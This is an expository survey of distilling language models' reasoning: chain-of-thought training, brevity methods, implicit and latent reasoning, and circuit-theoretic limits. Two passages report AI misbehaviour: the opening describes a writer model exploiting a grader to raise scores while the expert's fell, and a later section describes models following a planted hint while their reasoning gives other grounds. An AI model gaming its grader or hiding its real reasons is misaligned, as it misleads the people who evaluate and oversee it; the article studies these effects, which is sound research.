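In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) distilled an expert's judgement into a small grader model and used it to train another model. Qwen3-8B learned to write short stories, and a second copy of it graded them. Claude Opus 4.1 played the expert, standing in for a human whose time is scarce. It wrote a critique of each story and scored it out of 100.

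Training the writer directly on the expert's scores raised its stories' scores by 39 points, but took on the order of 100,000 gradings. Training it on an untrained grader's scores achieved only 8% of that improvement before the writer began to exploit the grader's weaknesses, raising the grader's scores while the expert's fell.

One of their solutions was context distillation. The grader received a story and the expert's feedback on it, then wrote its own assessment. Ye and Benton discarded assessments that mentioned the feedback and trained the grader to produce the rest from the story alone. Every few hundred steps, they collected new feedback on the writer's latest stories and trained the grader again. This recovered about 80% of the improvement with up to 20 times fewer expert gradings. It worked equally well with only the expert's written comments and no scores. Training the grader on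 the expert's full critiques did about as well with the same amount of data, and recovered the whole improvement with more data.

The trained grader still writes a critique before it gives a score. Ye and Benton also tried a grader that produced only a number, with as much data as their largest run, and the story-writing model learned to exploit it within 200 steps after every update. The written critique made the grader much harder to fool when the story-writing model was training to get high scores from it. In Meta's earlier result, a judge that gave only a verdict did better than one that explained itself, but that judge only had to assess a fixed set of answers.

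## What happens when the student is taught to write the reasoning out?

The students trained on debates still wrote out their solutions. So do most students in chain-of-thought distillation, which usually learn from a larger model's full solutions. This training can shorten what the student writes when the teacher's solutions come from a long search or when the teacher is instructed to be brief.

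### Reasons as training data

*Distilling Step-by-Step!* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a room 11 feet long and 15 feet wide, whose owner has 16 square feet of carpet. The question is how much more she needs to cover the floor, and the answer is 149 square feet. A student trained on the answer alone has to work out the rule from many such examples. The teacher's reasoning includes the rule that area equals length times width.

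In the simplest version, the student trains on the reasoning z followed by the answer y, as one text. For a question x, the loss is:

−ln p_S(z, y | x) = −ln p_S(z | x) − ln p_S(y | x, z)

The first term on the right trains the student to write the steps, and the second trains it to give the answer once the steps are written. For the second term, with 47 × 86, the student only has to add two partial products. A student trained on answers alone has the loss −ln p_S(y | x) and must do the whole multiplication at once. A small model has fewer layers to do that in, so it gains more from writing out the steps.

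Li, Hessel and colleagues (2023) used this loss in *Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation* to train a student with 1.3 billion weights on reasoning written by GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They discarded solutions with wrong answers, which were 34% to 45% of the total. The figures are percentages of correct answers on three multiple-choice question sets about common sense and elementary science.

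| Training | CommonsenseQA | QuaRel | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| Answers only | 63.0 | 59.0 | 60.2 |
| One chain of thought per question | 68.2 | 71.2 | 50.0 |
| Up to 30 chains per question | 67.0 | 83.8 | 67.0 |

When trained on one reasoning chain per question, the student did worse on OpenBookQA than when trained on answers alone. Going from 30 chains per question to 50 brought almost no improvement. Before training, the student's reasoning was often nonsense. Asked for the word for a large group of bees, it wrote that "only soft drink is used to describe a swarm of bees". People who compared the trained student's reasoning with that of a much larger GPT-3 model had no clear preference.

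Hsieh and colleagues trained on the reasoning and the answers as separate tasks:

L = L_label + λ · L_rationale

L_label is the loss on the answer, L_rationale is the loss on the teacher's reasoning, and λ sets the balance between them. A marker in front of each question determines whether the student writes the answer or the reasoning. After training, the student is given only the answer marker, so it writes no reasoning. The teacher was PaLM, with 540 billion weights, and the student below had 220 million.

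| Training | e-SNLI | ANLI | CommonsenseQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 88.4 | 43.6 | 62.2 | 62.6 |
| Reasoning, then answer, as one text | 88.9 | 43.5 | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| Reasoning and answer as separate tasks | 89.5 | 49.6 | 63.3 | 65.5 |

e-SNLI and ANLI test whether one sentence follows from another, and SVAMP contains arithmetic word problems. Training on a single text hardly helped a student this small. Training on separate tasks helped on all four sets, though by only about a point on two of them. On ANLI, a student with 770 million weights, trained on 80% of the questions, did better than PaLM with worked examples in its prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same student fell short of PaLM even with all the training questions.

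### Reasons that come after the answer

If a student improves without writing any reasoning, the reasons must be helping during training. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, tested this by moving the reasoning to after the answer, so that the student commits to an answer before it writes anything else. They also shuffled the words of the reasoning. Their student Phi-1.5 got these scores on CommonsenseQA:

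| Training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 67.8 |
| Reasoning, then answer | 70.8 |
| Answer, then reasoning | 72.6 |
| Shuffled reasoning, then answer | 19.4 |
| Answer, then shuffled reasoning | 72.2 |

The other two students and the other two question sets showed the same pattern. A student that learns to write scrambled text before it answers ends up guessing, but scrambled text after the answer does almost no harm. A handful of words that link the question to the answer worked as well as the full reasoning. On these questions, the student seems to learn from the reasoning which ideas belong together. The same may not hold for mathematics, where each step depends on the result of the one before.

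Wadhwa and colleagues also showed their teacher the correct answer before it wrote its reasoning, which may have made the reasoning worse to imitate. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two otherwise identical training runs and finds that showing the teacher the answer lowered the student's score by 16.2 points on a set of 500 maths problems. Most of the harm came from solutions that state the answer early and then justify it. These solutions all end with the correct answer, so a filter that checks final answers doesn't remove them. Telling the teacher to derive the answer before stating it recovered about two-thirds of the loss. When the teacher never saw the answer, the student scored 95.1, about the same as its 95.2 before training, because it already had little left to learn from these problems.

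### The students of DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, along with six smaller models trained on its outputs. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek, 2025) describes fine-tuning open Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples from R1, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. The columns give scores on competition maths, graduate-level science questions and programming problems.

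| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| R1 student, 1.5 billion weights | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| R1 student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| R1 student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on competition maths but much lower on science and programming. It probably learned how R1 works through problems, but the science questions also required facts that a model of its size doesn't store.

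The 32-billion-weight student also did far better than a similar model that had to discover long reasoning on its own. DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning on small models gave no meaningful gains, and the models repeated themselves as their answers grew longer. A small model can evidently imitate a way of reasoning that it would struggle to discover on its own. DeepSeek adds that going beyond human intelligence may still take stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

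Students can also learn to imitate long reasoning without reasoning well. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes distilled models that repeat themselves or keep reconsidering until they reach the length limit. In one example, the model offers to help the user, writes "Wait" and "Alternatively", and never finishes. A stronger teacher doesn't always fix this. Song and Zheng cite work on distillation during a model's original training, in which a student of a given size improved with better teachers up to a point, then got worse.

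Small models have improved a great deal since then. In the 2026 experiments by Tian and colleagues, Qwen3-8B scored 75.3 on AIME 2024 before training. It reached 80.6 after self-distillation with a teacher that saw only the category of each problem. That is level with R1, whose base model has 671 billion weights. (The 80.6 is the best of eight saved versions, on thirty questions that were public well before 2026.)

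### Turning a search into one chain

Tree of Thoughts searches for a good solution by having the model propose several next steps at each point, judge how promising each one is, and continue only from the best. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Preference Optimization*, had the model propose ten steps at a time and keep five, without an answer key. They then trained the same model to write the winning chain of reasoning directly.

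Zhang, Du and colleagues paired each step of a winning chain with the steps it had beaten, and trained the model to prefer the winning step. Fine-tuning on the winning chains alone would have discarded the rejected steps. The table gives average accuracy on seven question sets covering arithmetic, fact-checking and linking several facts.

| Model | Search | Fine-tuned on winning chains | Trained on each choice of step | Seconds per question: search | Seconds per question: trained model |
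|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 39.1 | 38.3 | 40.9 | 1,749 | 38 |
| Llama-2-13B | 45.8 | 43.1 | 45.2 | 2,187 | 56 |
| Mistral-7B | 47.8 | 45.8 | 49.1 | 4,229 | 48 |

The trained models matched or nearly matched the search in a small fraction of the time, and improved on their own earlier chains by 4.3 points on average. Training the models to prefer whole winning chains over whole losing ones worked less well than plain fine-tuning. Two chains from the same search often start with the same steps, and for those steps the push towards the winner cancels the push away from the loser.

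The student writes one chain of reasoning, whereas the search wrote dozens of candidate steps. Part of the deliberation has therefore moved into the student's weights, and the student still writes out the rest as text.

Reasoning models now do much of this searching inside a single chain. DeepSeek tried training with tree search and gave up, partly because text can branch in too many ways. R1 learned through reinforcement learning to write down an approach, notice a problem and go back. In DeepSeek's tests on problems from 93 maths competitions held in 2024, R1 solved 61.8% and wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. Voting among many GPT-4o answers hardly helped, since separate attempts can't build on one another. At the price of Claude Fable 5.2's output, 8,793 tokens would cost 35 cents per problem.

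### Training a model to be brief

A student distilled from a model that reasons at length tends to write long reasoning too. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that distillation can encourage a student to reproduce long reasoning that it doesn't need.

The older remedy is to shorten the teacher's solutions and train the student on the result. TokenSkip, one of the methods that *Better Starts, Better Ends* (2026) reviews, trains a model to skip the less important tokens. The amount removed matters. When Wadhwa and colleagues blanked out up to a fifth of the words in reasoning that came before the answer, their students lost little accuracy. At 60%, the students did worse than those that had trained on answers alone. (A student may cope better with a well-edited short solution than with one full of gaps.)

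The newer remedy is to use context distillation with an instruction to be concise. In a method called CRISP, the student answers at its usual length, and a teacher with the instruction in its context scores every token. Suppose the student has correctly worked out that 47 × 86 is 4,042 and starts to check it a third time. The teacher gives the first word of that check a low probability, so training makes the student less likely to write it, even without the instruction. CRISP doesn't need correct answers to the training questions, because the instruction is the only thing the teacher has that the student lacks.

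An instruction to be brief is sometimes too weak a signal. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation* (2026) scores the student's text with two teacher contexts, one asking for light thinking and one for heavy thinking, and trains on the difference:

ln p_T(token | light) − ln p_T(token | heavy)

If "wait" has a probability of 0.05 with the light instruction and 0.40 with the heavy one, the difference in log probability is −2.08, and training discourages the word. If "so" has probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30, the difference is +0.69, and training encourages it. Words that are equally likely with either instruction score about zero. In a test with an 8-billion-weight teacher and a 2-billion-weight student, the light instruction alone did not make the student's reasoning efficient, but contrasting the two instructions made its answers shorter and more accurate.

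Shorter reasoning can be more accurate because a model that keeps going may replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The main risk of shortening all reasoning equally is on hard problems, which need more of it. R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens on simple competition problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. The students that Kaur and colleagues trained stopped checking their work, and they fell behind mainly when they were allowed long answers. A developer who tests a shortened model only on easy questions could miss the loss of accuracy.

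### Does the student use the reasoning it has copied?

Li, Hessel and colleagues warned in 2023 that a model's answer might not come from the steps it writes out. They saw many cases in which the reasoning looked promising but the final few tokens gave a wrong answer.

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, asked models multiple-choice questions about common sense, law-school logic and science, and compared their answers before and after reasoning. Three R1 students changed their answer 65% of the time, compared with 24% for models that had learned to reason by reinforcement learning and 25% for ordinary chat models. The students seem to depend heavily on the reasoning. Their confidence in their final answer often jumped near the end of it, and many of their changes corrected a mistake. They also started out much less certain, so learning to write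 out reasoning had not made them good at answering directly.

Other tests alter the written reasoning and check whether the answer changes. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) compares cutting off the last part of a chain with inserting a wrong value there. Cutting did less damage, especially to R1 students, while models often copied the wrong value into their answer. A model that still answers correctly after the cut may have finished the reasoning in its activations, or it may have seen the question in training. The copying shows that the written text affects the answer.

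Reasoning can affect an answer and still leave out the real reason for it. Lewis-Lim and colleagues added a line to some questions saying that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option, chosen at random. Sometimes a model switched to that option, but its reasoning did not give the hint as the cause. In two of the R1 students, confidence in the suggested option still rose step by step through such reasoning, so the steps were helping to move the model towards that option while giving other grounds for it.

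The copied reasoning can also get worse as the answers get better. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-8B on a DeepSeek model's solutions to medical exam questions, then had another model check each step for factual errors.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, single attempt | 72.9% | 76.3% |
| Correct answers, majority of 64 attempts | 74.7% | 84.4% |
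| Steps with an error | 30.6% | 50.3% |
| Steps with an error, where both models answered correctly | 22.1% | 37.5% |

A clinical expert who checked 150 steps without knowing which model had written them found the same order, with errors in 27.4% of the original model's steps, 40.7% of the student's and 2.4% of the teacher's. Filtering by correct answers would not remove the problem, as the last row of the table shows. Most of the gain in accuracy came from questions where the right option was already the original model's second choice. The student apparently learned to choose better among options it already considered, and to imitate an expert's writing without gaining the expert's knowledge.

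The effect seems to depend on the subject and the student. It appeared in larger Qwen models and in Llama-3.1-8B, but Jiang and colleagues treat their tests on school maths, competition maths and general science as showing its limits. The answer to a medical question is one letter, so a student can get it right despite several false claims in its explanation. In maths, a false step is more likely to make the answer wrong. Mistral-7B, which was much weaker to begin with, made fewer errors in its steps after training, because the teacher's solutions taught it skills it had lacked.

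## Can a model learn to skip the written reasoning?

In one early experiment, a model learned to skip the written steps without losing accuracy. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned T5-small, a small language model, on 500 worked additions. By writing out the steps, it could then add numbers of up to eight digits with 93% accuracy. They kept only its final sums and trained the model to produce each sum straight from the question. Its accuracy on direct answers rose from 0% to 95%, and it processed an eighth as many tokens as when it wrote out the steps.

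Other ways of using the same amount of data did worse. Training first on the steps and then on bare answers gave 72%, and training on steps and answers as separate tasks gave 61%.

The result was much weaker for TK-Instruct, the instruction-following model with 11 billion weights. Its direct accuracy on eight-digit addition rose only from 1% to 17%. Snell and colleagues had mixed 10,000 additions with 65,536 examples of other tasks so the model would not forget how to follow instructions, and its score on those tasks held steady. The model also improved from 17% to 30% on simple word problems, such as how many turkeys two people have in total.

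An 11-billion-weight model surely has room for a method of adding that fits into T5-small. The likelier obstacle is practice, since about 87% of the larger model's training examples had nothing to do with addition. The contrast suggests that a developer can compile a narrow skill into a specialised model quite cheaply, but that adding the same skill to a general model without disturbing the rest takes much more training. (The two experiments differed in other ways, so this is a guess.)

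### Two ways to take the steps out

Multiplication is harder than addition, and early research on implicit chains of thought used it as a test, alongside school maths. Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, trained a student on the teacher's internal activations instead of its text:

1. The teacher learns to write out the steps. While it writes, the software records its activations, which form a grid with one row per layer and one column per token of reasoning.
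2. The software takes one vector (a list of numbers) from each layer, moving diagonally from an early token at the lowest layer to a late token at the highest. The student learns to answer with these vectors in place of its own activations just after the question.
3. The student won't have the teacher's vectors in use, so another network, the emulator, learns to predict them from the question alone, one per layer.
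4. The emulator and the student then train together on final answers, and are free to drift away from the teacher's method.

The emulator therefore works through the reasoning layer by layer, as the teacher did word by word. The diagonal matters because each layer has to take in only a little more of the reasoning than the layer below. On four-digit multiplication, taking the vectors along the diagonal gave 100% accuracy on the validation problems, while taking them all from the first token gave 29.9%.

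Word problems needed a further change. A teacher might write 30 + 25 in one solution and 25 + 30 in another, and an emulator trained to minimise its average error predicts a blend of the two that matches neither. Letting the emulator choose among several candidate vectors raised accuracy on school maths from 11.2% to 20.2%.

Six months later, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, dropped the emulator and simply deleted the written steps a few at a time. Take 12 × 34, which is 48 + 360. The model works with the digits in reverse order, so its chain of thought reads 8 4 + 0 6 3 and its answer 8 0 4. It first learns to write all of this. Training then deletes the first 8, and the model has to continue from the question straight to 4 + 0 6 3. Next the 4 goes, then the plus sign, until the answer directly follows the question. The loss is:

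L = −ln p( z₍ₛ₊₁₎ … zₘ, y | x )

x is the question, z₁ to zₘ are the tokens of reasoning, y is the answer, and s is the number of tokens deleted so far. When s is zero, this is ordinary training on written reasoning. When s reaches m, it is training on direct answers. Deng and colleagues describe each stage as context distillation of a single token.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. GPT-2 is a family of small OpenAI models from 2019. The Small version has 12 layers and the Medium version has 24.

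| Task and model | Direct training | Copying activations | Gradual deletion | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 digits, GPT-2 Small | 29 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 × 5 digits, GPT-2 Small | 1 | 10 | 95 | 100 |
| 5 × 5 digits, GPT-2 Medium | 2 | 96 | – | 100 |
| 9 × 9 digits, GPT-2 Small | 0 | – | 99 | 100 |
| School maths, GPT-2 Medium | 17 | 22 | 35 | 44 |
| School maths, Phi-3 3.8B | 28 | – | 31 | 74 |
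| School maths, Mistral 7B | 38 | – | 51 | 68 |

The written solution to a nine-digit multiplication takes 246 tokens, and the model that skips it is 11 times faster. At eleven digits, GPT-2 Small could no longer learn to skip all the written steps. When it skipped only some of them, it still got over 70% of the problems right and was four times as fast as when it wrote out every step.

The results on school maths are less encouraging. Gradual deletion recovered 13 of the 30 points that Mistral 7B gained from written steps, and only 3 of the 46 that Phi-3 gained. This was still better than the result of Yu and colleagues, who removed all the steps at once and recovered none of the gain.

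### Why gradual deletion works where sudden deletion fails

At each stage of gradual deletion, the model loses only one or a few more tokens of the chain, and it can learn to work out their content internally while the remaining tokens still guide it. Deleting too quickly can make training fail. For seven-digit multiplication, deleting 8 tokens in each pass through the training data worked, but deleting 16 did not. Deleting from the end of the chain also worked badly. Deng and colleagues suspect that the model can work out early steps while it reads the question, whereas late steps depend on the early ones and leave only a few positions in which to compute them.

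If the written reasoning is deleted suddenly, the model has to work out every intermediate result at once, with only the final answer to learn from. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) looked inside small models to see what goes wrong. A two-layer model trained on four-digit multiplication with gradual deletion got 100% right. The same model trained directly got about 1%, and a twelve-layer model trained directly did no better.

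Some digits of a product depend on more single-digit multiplications than others. For 47 × 86, the last digit depends only on 7 × 6 = 42, which gives 2 and carries 4. The tens digit depends on 7 × 8, 4 × 6 and the carry, which add up to 56 + 24 + 4 = 84, giving 4 and carrying 8. With two four-digit numbers, each of the harder middle digits depends on at least ten single-digit multiplications.

The directly trained models learned the two lowest digits and the highest one almost immediately, and then the third-lowest. They never learned the other four. A model that has only some of the necessary products still gets the digit wrong, so small adjustments bring no improvement and training stalls. In the model trained by gradual deletion, the first layer multiplied pairs of digits and stored the products at earlier positions in the text, and the second layer retrieved the ones needed for each digit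 of the answer.

Bai and colleagues then added a second target to the direct training, so that the two-layer model had to predict both the answer and the running total behind each digit (the 84 in the example). It reached 99% without seeing any written steps. Two layers were evidently enough for the whole procedure, but the model did not learn it from answers alone.

Training on written steps is only one way to teach a model to multiply directly. Deng and colleagues cite a project that trained GPT-2 Small to multiply 14-digit numbers directly by mixing shorter multiplications into the training data. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the difficulty comes from writing the problem on a single line. A model with 321 weights can do the multiplication when the digits are laid out in a two-dimensional grid. But these methods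 depend on knowing the structure of multiplication in advance, and word problems have no standard layout.

Gradual deletion needs only written solutions, but it is fragile. Deng and colleagues report two runs on nine-digit multiplication that differed only in their random starting point. One succeeded and the other failed. *CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on school maths with Llama-3.2-1B, a model with a billion weights. It scored 19.0%, compared with 30.9% from direct training. When the written solutions were in full sentences instead of bare equations, GPT-2 scored 3.2% with gradual deletion and 19.1% with direct training.

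### Vectors in place of words

Latent reasoning is a compromise between written steps and a direct answer. In Coconut, a method from Meta, the model feeds the top layer's output vector back into the bottom layer after each forward pass, instead of picking a token. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, 2024) call each of these vectors a continuous thought.

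The model writes no words, but it still computes intermediate steps before answering. Each vector takes another forward pass and builds on the one before, so the model can carry a result from its highest layer back to its lowest, as it can with written text. It needs fewer passes than written reasoning does. On school maths, six vectors replaced about 25 tokens.

Coconut uses the training schedule of gradual deletion but replaces each deleted step with two vectors. GPT-2 scored 34.1% on school maths with this method, compared with 42.9% when it wrote out its steps and 16.5% when trained to answer directly. It needed both the schedule and the vectors to reach 34.1%. It scored 14.4% when trained with the vectors from the start and 21.6% with the schedule alone.

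On a logic puzzle that requires finding a path through linked invented facts, Coconut scored 97.0%, compared with 77.5% for written reasoning. Nearly all of the gain came from the gradual training, since the same schedule without vectors scored 95.5%. Hao and colleagues instead attribute the gain to the vectors, which they say can keep several possible next steps open at once, whereas writing a step requires choosing one.

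CODI applies the idea behind context distillation to activations. One model plays both roles. As the teacher, it reads the question and the written steps, then the words "The answer is:". As the student, it reads the question, produces six vectors, then reads the same words. The colon is the last thing before the answer, and training pulls the student's activations there towards the teacher's:

L_KD = (1/M) Σₗ | h_teacher(l) − h_student(l) |

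h(l) is the activation at layer l, and M is the number of layers. Two ordinary losses, for writing out the reasoning and for giving the correct answer, go alongside this one. Without the matching term, GPT-2's accuracy fell from 43.7% to 24.5%. Shen and colleagues also had to cut the last step from the teacher's text. That step contains the answer, and a teacher that can copy it doesn't need to have the reasoning in its activations. Leaving it in lowered accuracy to 31.7%.

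These are the scores that they report for school maths:

| Method | Extra steps before the answer | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct training | 0 | 19.1 | 30.9 |
| Gradual deletion | 0 | 30.1 | 19.0 |
| Coconut | 6 vectors | 34.1 | – |
| CODI | 6 vectors | 43.7 | 55.6 |
| Written steps | about 25 tokens | 44.1 | 61.6 |

CODI matched written reasoning on the smaller model and ran 2.7 times faster, but it fell 6 points short on the larger one.

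Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *System-1.5 Reasoning*, tried to spend less computation on easy steps. They first trained a student to reason in vectors by matching a teacher's activations. They then sorted the steps of each written solution into standalone steps and steps that combine earlier results, and trained small switches inside the model to send the standalone steps through fewer layers. When a step stops early at some layer, its result can also go directly to the same layer of the next step.

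On school maths, this method cut the steps before the answer from 26 to 2 and scored 46.66%, compared with 46.94% for written reasoning. Coconut and CODI also used two steps in the same comparison. The shortcuts roughly halved the computation per step, which made the method 20 times faster than written reasoning, while CODI was 13 times faster.

### The strongest results of 2026

Until this year, latent methods fell further behind written reasoning as models grew. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, nearly closed the gap on a model with 3 billion weights. Their method, LOTUS, puts 150 blank positions between the question and the answer and runs them all through the model together for six loops, adding each loop's output to the original input before the next. During training, each position has to predict a specific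 token of the written solution, so its vector is trained as directly as written reasoning would be.

LOTUS scored 70.0% on school maths, compared with 71.5% for written steps, 60.8% for CODI and 38.3% for direct training. Its reasoning took 133 milliseconds, compared with 339 for written steps. When the written solutions were in full sentences, LOTUS matched written steps on accuracy and was 6.9 times faster.

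Accuracy depends on the number of sequential loops. Separate models trained with four loops scored 52.6%, and those trained with two scored 14.6%, which is worse than not reasoning. The model processes blank positions in parallel, and using more than about thirty of them made little difference.

*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (October 2026) reports 97% of the accuracy of written reasoning at 3.9 times the speed. In *LoRi*, Solgi, Tian and Zhang (2026) match the teacher's activations only along the few directions that account for most of their variation, and come close to written reasoning without reaching it.

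All of these tests use school maths, where written solutions are short. *Latent-GRPO* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to latent reasoning on competition problems. Each of its vectors is a weighted blend of the model's most likely tokens, so it stays closer to language than Coconut's. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) lets the model switch back to text for steps where exact numbers matter. The table compares them on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

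| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written, fine-tuned | 67.4 | 13.4 | 6.8 | 32.1 | 4,798 |
| Latent, fine-tuned | 64.9 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 29.7 | 1,309 |
| Written, reinforcement learning | 75.2 | 16.6 | 19.8 | 38.3 | 5,466 |
| Latent, reinforcement learning | 80.4 | 26.6 | 23.2 | 36.7 | 1,649 |
| Latent with some text, reinforcement learning | 82.3 | 26.9 | 25.8 | 38.6 | 1,546 |

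Here latent reasoning beats written reasoning on hard maths with chains less than a third as long. The latent model did worse than the written one after fine-tuning alone, and did better only after it practised with rewards for correct answers. A chain of 1,649 steps is also far from a direct answer.

### Problems unlike the training set

There is little evidence that the methods that removed the steps completely generalise. Snell's general model transferred a little of its addition ability to word problems. Deng's multiplication data for each size contained only numbers of that length, so the model that scored 99% on nine-digit numbers had trained on 808,000 problems of exactly that kind.

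Researchers have tested latent methods more widely, usually by training on school maths and then trying three other collections of arithmetic problems. GSM-Hard takes the original questions and replaces the numbers with much larger ones. MultiArith has simpler problems with several steps, and SVAMP rewords simple problems to catch models that rely on surface patterns. Fan and colleagues give these scores for Llama-3.2-3B:

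| Method | School maths | GSM-Hard | MultiArith | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct training | 38.3 | 9.5 | 88.7 | 52.9 |
| CODI | 60.8 | 14.3 | 98.7 | 73.3 |
| LOTUS | 70.0 | 16.0 | 99.9 | 75.7 |
| Written steps | 71.5 | 17.0 | 98.3 | 71.0 |

Models that use latent reasoning handle reworded questions as well as models that write out their steps, or slightly better. Shen and colleagues suggest that models trained on written steps memorise more because they have an exact text to imitate. Every method, including written reasoning, fails on larger numbers. The flow-matching method was weaker on SVAMP, where nearly half the questions contain an irrelevant number, which is rare in its training data.

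System-1.5 Reasoning is the only one of these methods whose own training has produced results on questions outside maths and logic, and those results are hard to trust. On StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, it scored 48.6% and written reasoning scored 47.6%, both no better than random guessing. Its GSM-Hard scores of around 38% are also more than twice what Fan's larger model got with written steps, so the two tests can't have been the same.

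The number of steps also generalises poorly. Six loops suit LOTUS because 99% of the school problems need six steps or fewer, and giving the trained model a seventh loop lowered its score slightly, to 69.3%. Latent-GRPO's model has much longer chains, but its advantage was limited to maths. On GPQA's graduate-level science questions, it scored 1.6 points below written reasoning, while the version that keeps some steps in text matched written reasoning.

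## What can a direct answer not compute?

The loops in LOTUS gave the model extra passes through its layers. An ordinary model that answers directly has only one pass before the first token of its answer. If each layer does one step of a calculation, a model with 48 layers can do at most 48 steps that depend on one another. A longer question lets the model compute at more positions in parallel, but it doesn't add layers.

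If a 48-layer model writes ten tokens before it answers, it makes eleven forward passes, so a result can go through up to 528 layers before the answer.

What matters is the longest run of steps in which each needs the one before, and this can be shorter than the total number of steps. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested models on generated sums such as this one, where the half-brackets mean rounding down:

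(77 − −56) − (−65 − (⌊−35 × 23 / 30⌋ × −68))

The calculation has six operations. Five of them have to happen in order: −35 × 23 gives −805, dividing that by 30 and rounding down gives −27, multiplying by −68 gives 1,836, subtracting that from −65 gives −1,901, and subtracting that from 133 gives 2,034. The sixth, which produces the 133, can happen alongside any of the first four.

### Sixty-four lookups in six rounds

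Suppose there are 64 numbered boxes, each containing a slip with a box number on it. The slips are shuffled, and every number appears once. You open box 1, go to the box named on its slip, open that one, and carry on until you have followed 64 slips. Finding the final box normally takes 64 lookups in a row, because you can't open the next box until you have read the slip in the current one.

There is a quicker way if you have plenty of helpers. Here it is with 8 boxes and 8 steps:

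| Starting box | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 step (the slips) | 4 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| After 2 steps | 7 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| After 4 steps | 6 | 7 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| After 8 steps | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 3 |

Each row comes from applying the row above it twice. For example, two steps from box 1 lead to box 7, and two steps from box 7 lead to box 6, so four steps from box 1 lead to box 6. One helper can fill in each column, and helpers working on the same row don't have to wait for each other. Following the slips one at a time from box 1 gives 4, 7, 2, 6, 1, 4, 7 and 2, which agrees with the last row.

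With 64 boxes, this takes six rounds, because 2 to the 6th power is 64, and a million steps would take 20 rounds. For the 64 boxes, it takes 384 lookups instead of 64, but only six of them have to happen one after another. A Transformer does the same kind of work at every position at once, so about six layers could in principle replace 64 written steps.

The doubling trick works because the whole table is small enough to write down. Suppose we start with 2 and repeatedly square, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time. This gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and so on. A table of all possible remainders would have only 77 entries, so the trick would work here too. But with a 600-digit number in place of 77, the table would need about 10⁶⁰⁰ entries. Cryptographers can skip ahead if they know the number's prime factors. Without the factors, the published methods do the squarings one after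 another, and a model would have to do the same.

Even long deliberation therefore compresses well when a model can do the work in parallel, as it can for addition and multiplication. A model can compute all the single-digit products in a multiplication at once, and a circuit of fixed depth can add them up. So the success of Snell's and Deng's groups with direct arithmetic is weak evidence about tasks like repeated squaring.

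### The theorems and their assumptions

Theorists study these limits with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each turn yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from input to output. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) starts from William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal's earlier result that a circuit of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, whose depth doesn't grow with the length of the input, can do whatever a Transformer does in one pass. A majority gate outputs yes if most of its inputs are yes. The result assumes that the number of layers is fixed and that the precision of the model's internal numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

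In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much the model gains by writing first. The answer depends on how fast the amount of writing grows with the length of the input:

| Tokens written before the answer | What the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only what fixed-depth circuits can solve |
| Grows with the logarithm of the input's length | Only slightly more |
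| Grows in proportion to the input's length | Also anything that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can check in one reading |
| Grows as a polynomial in the input's length | Exactly what an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The usual name for the problems in the last row is P, and it includes most of what people call efficient computation.

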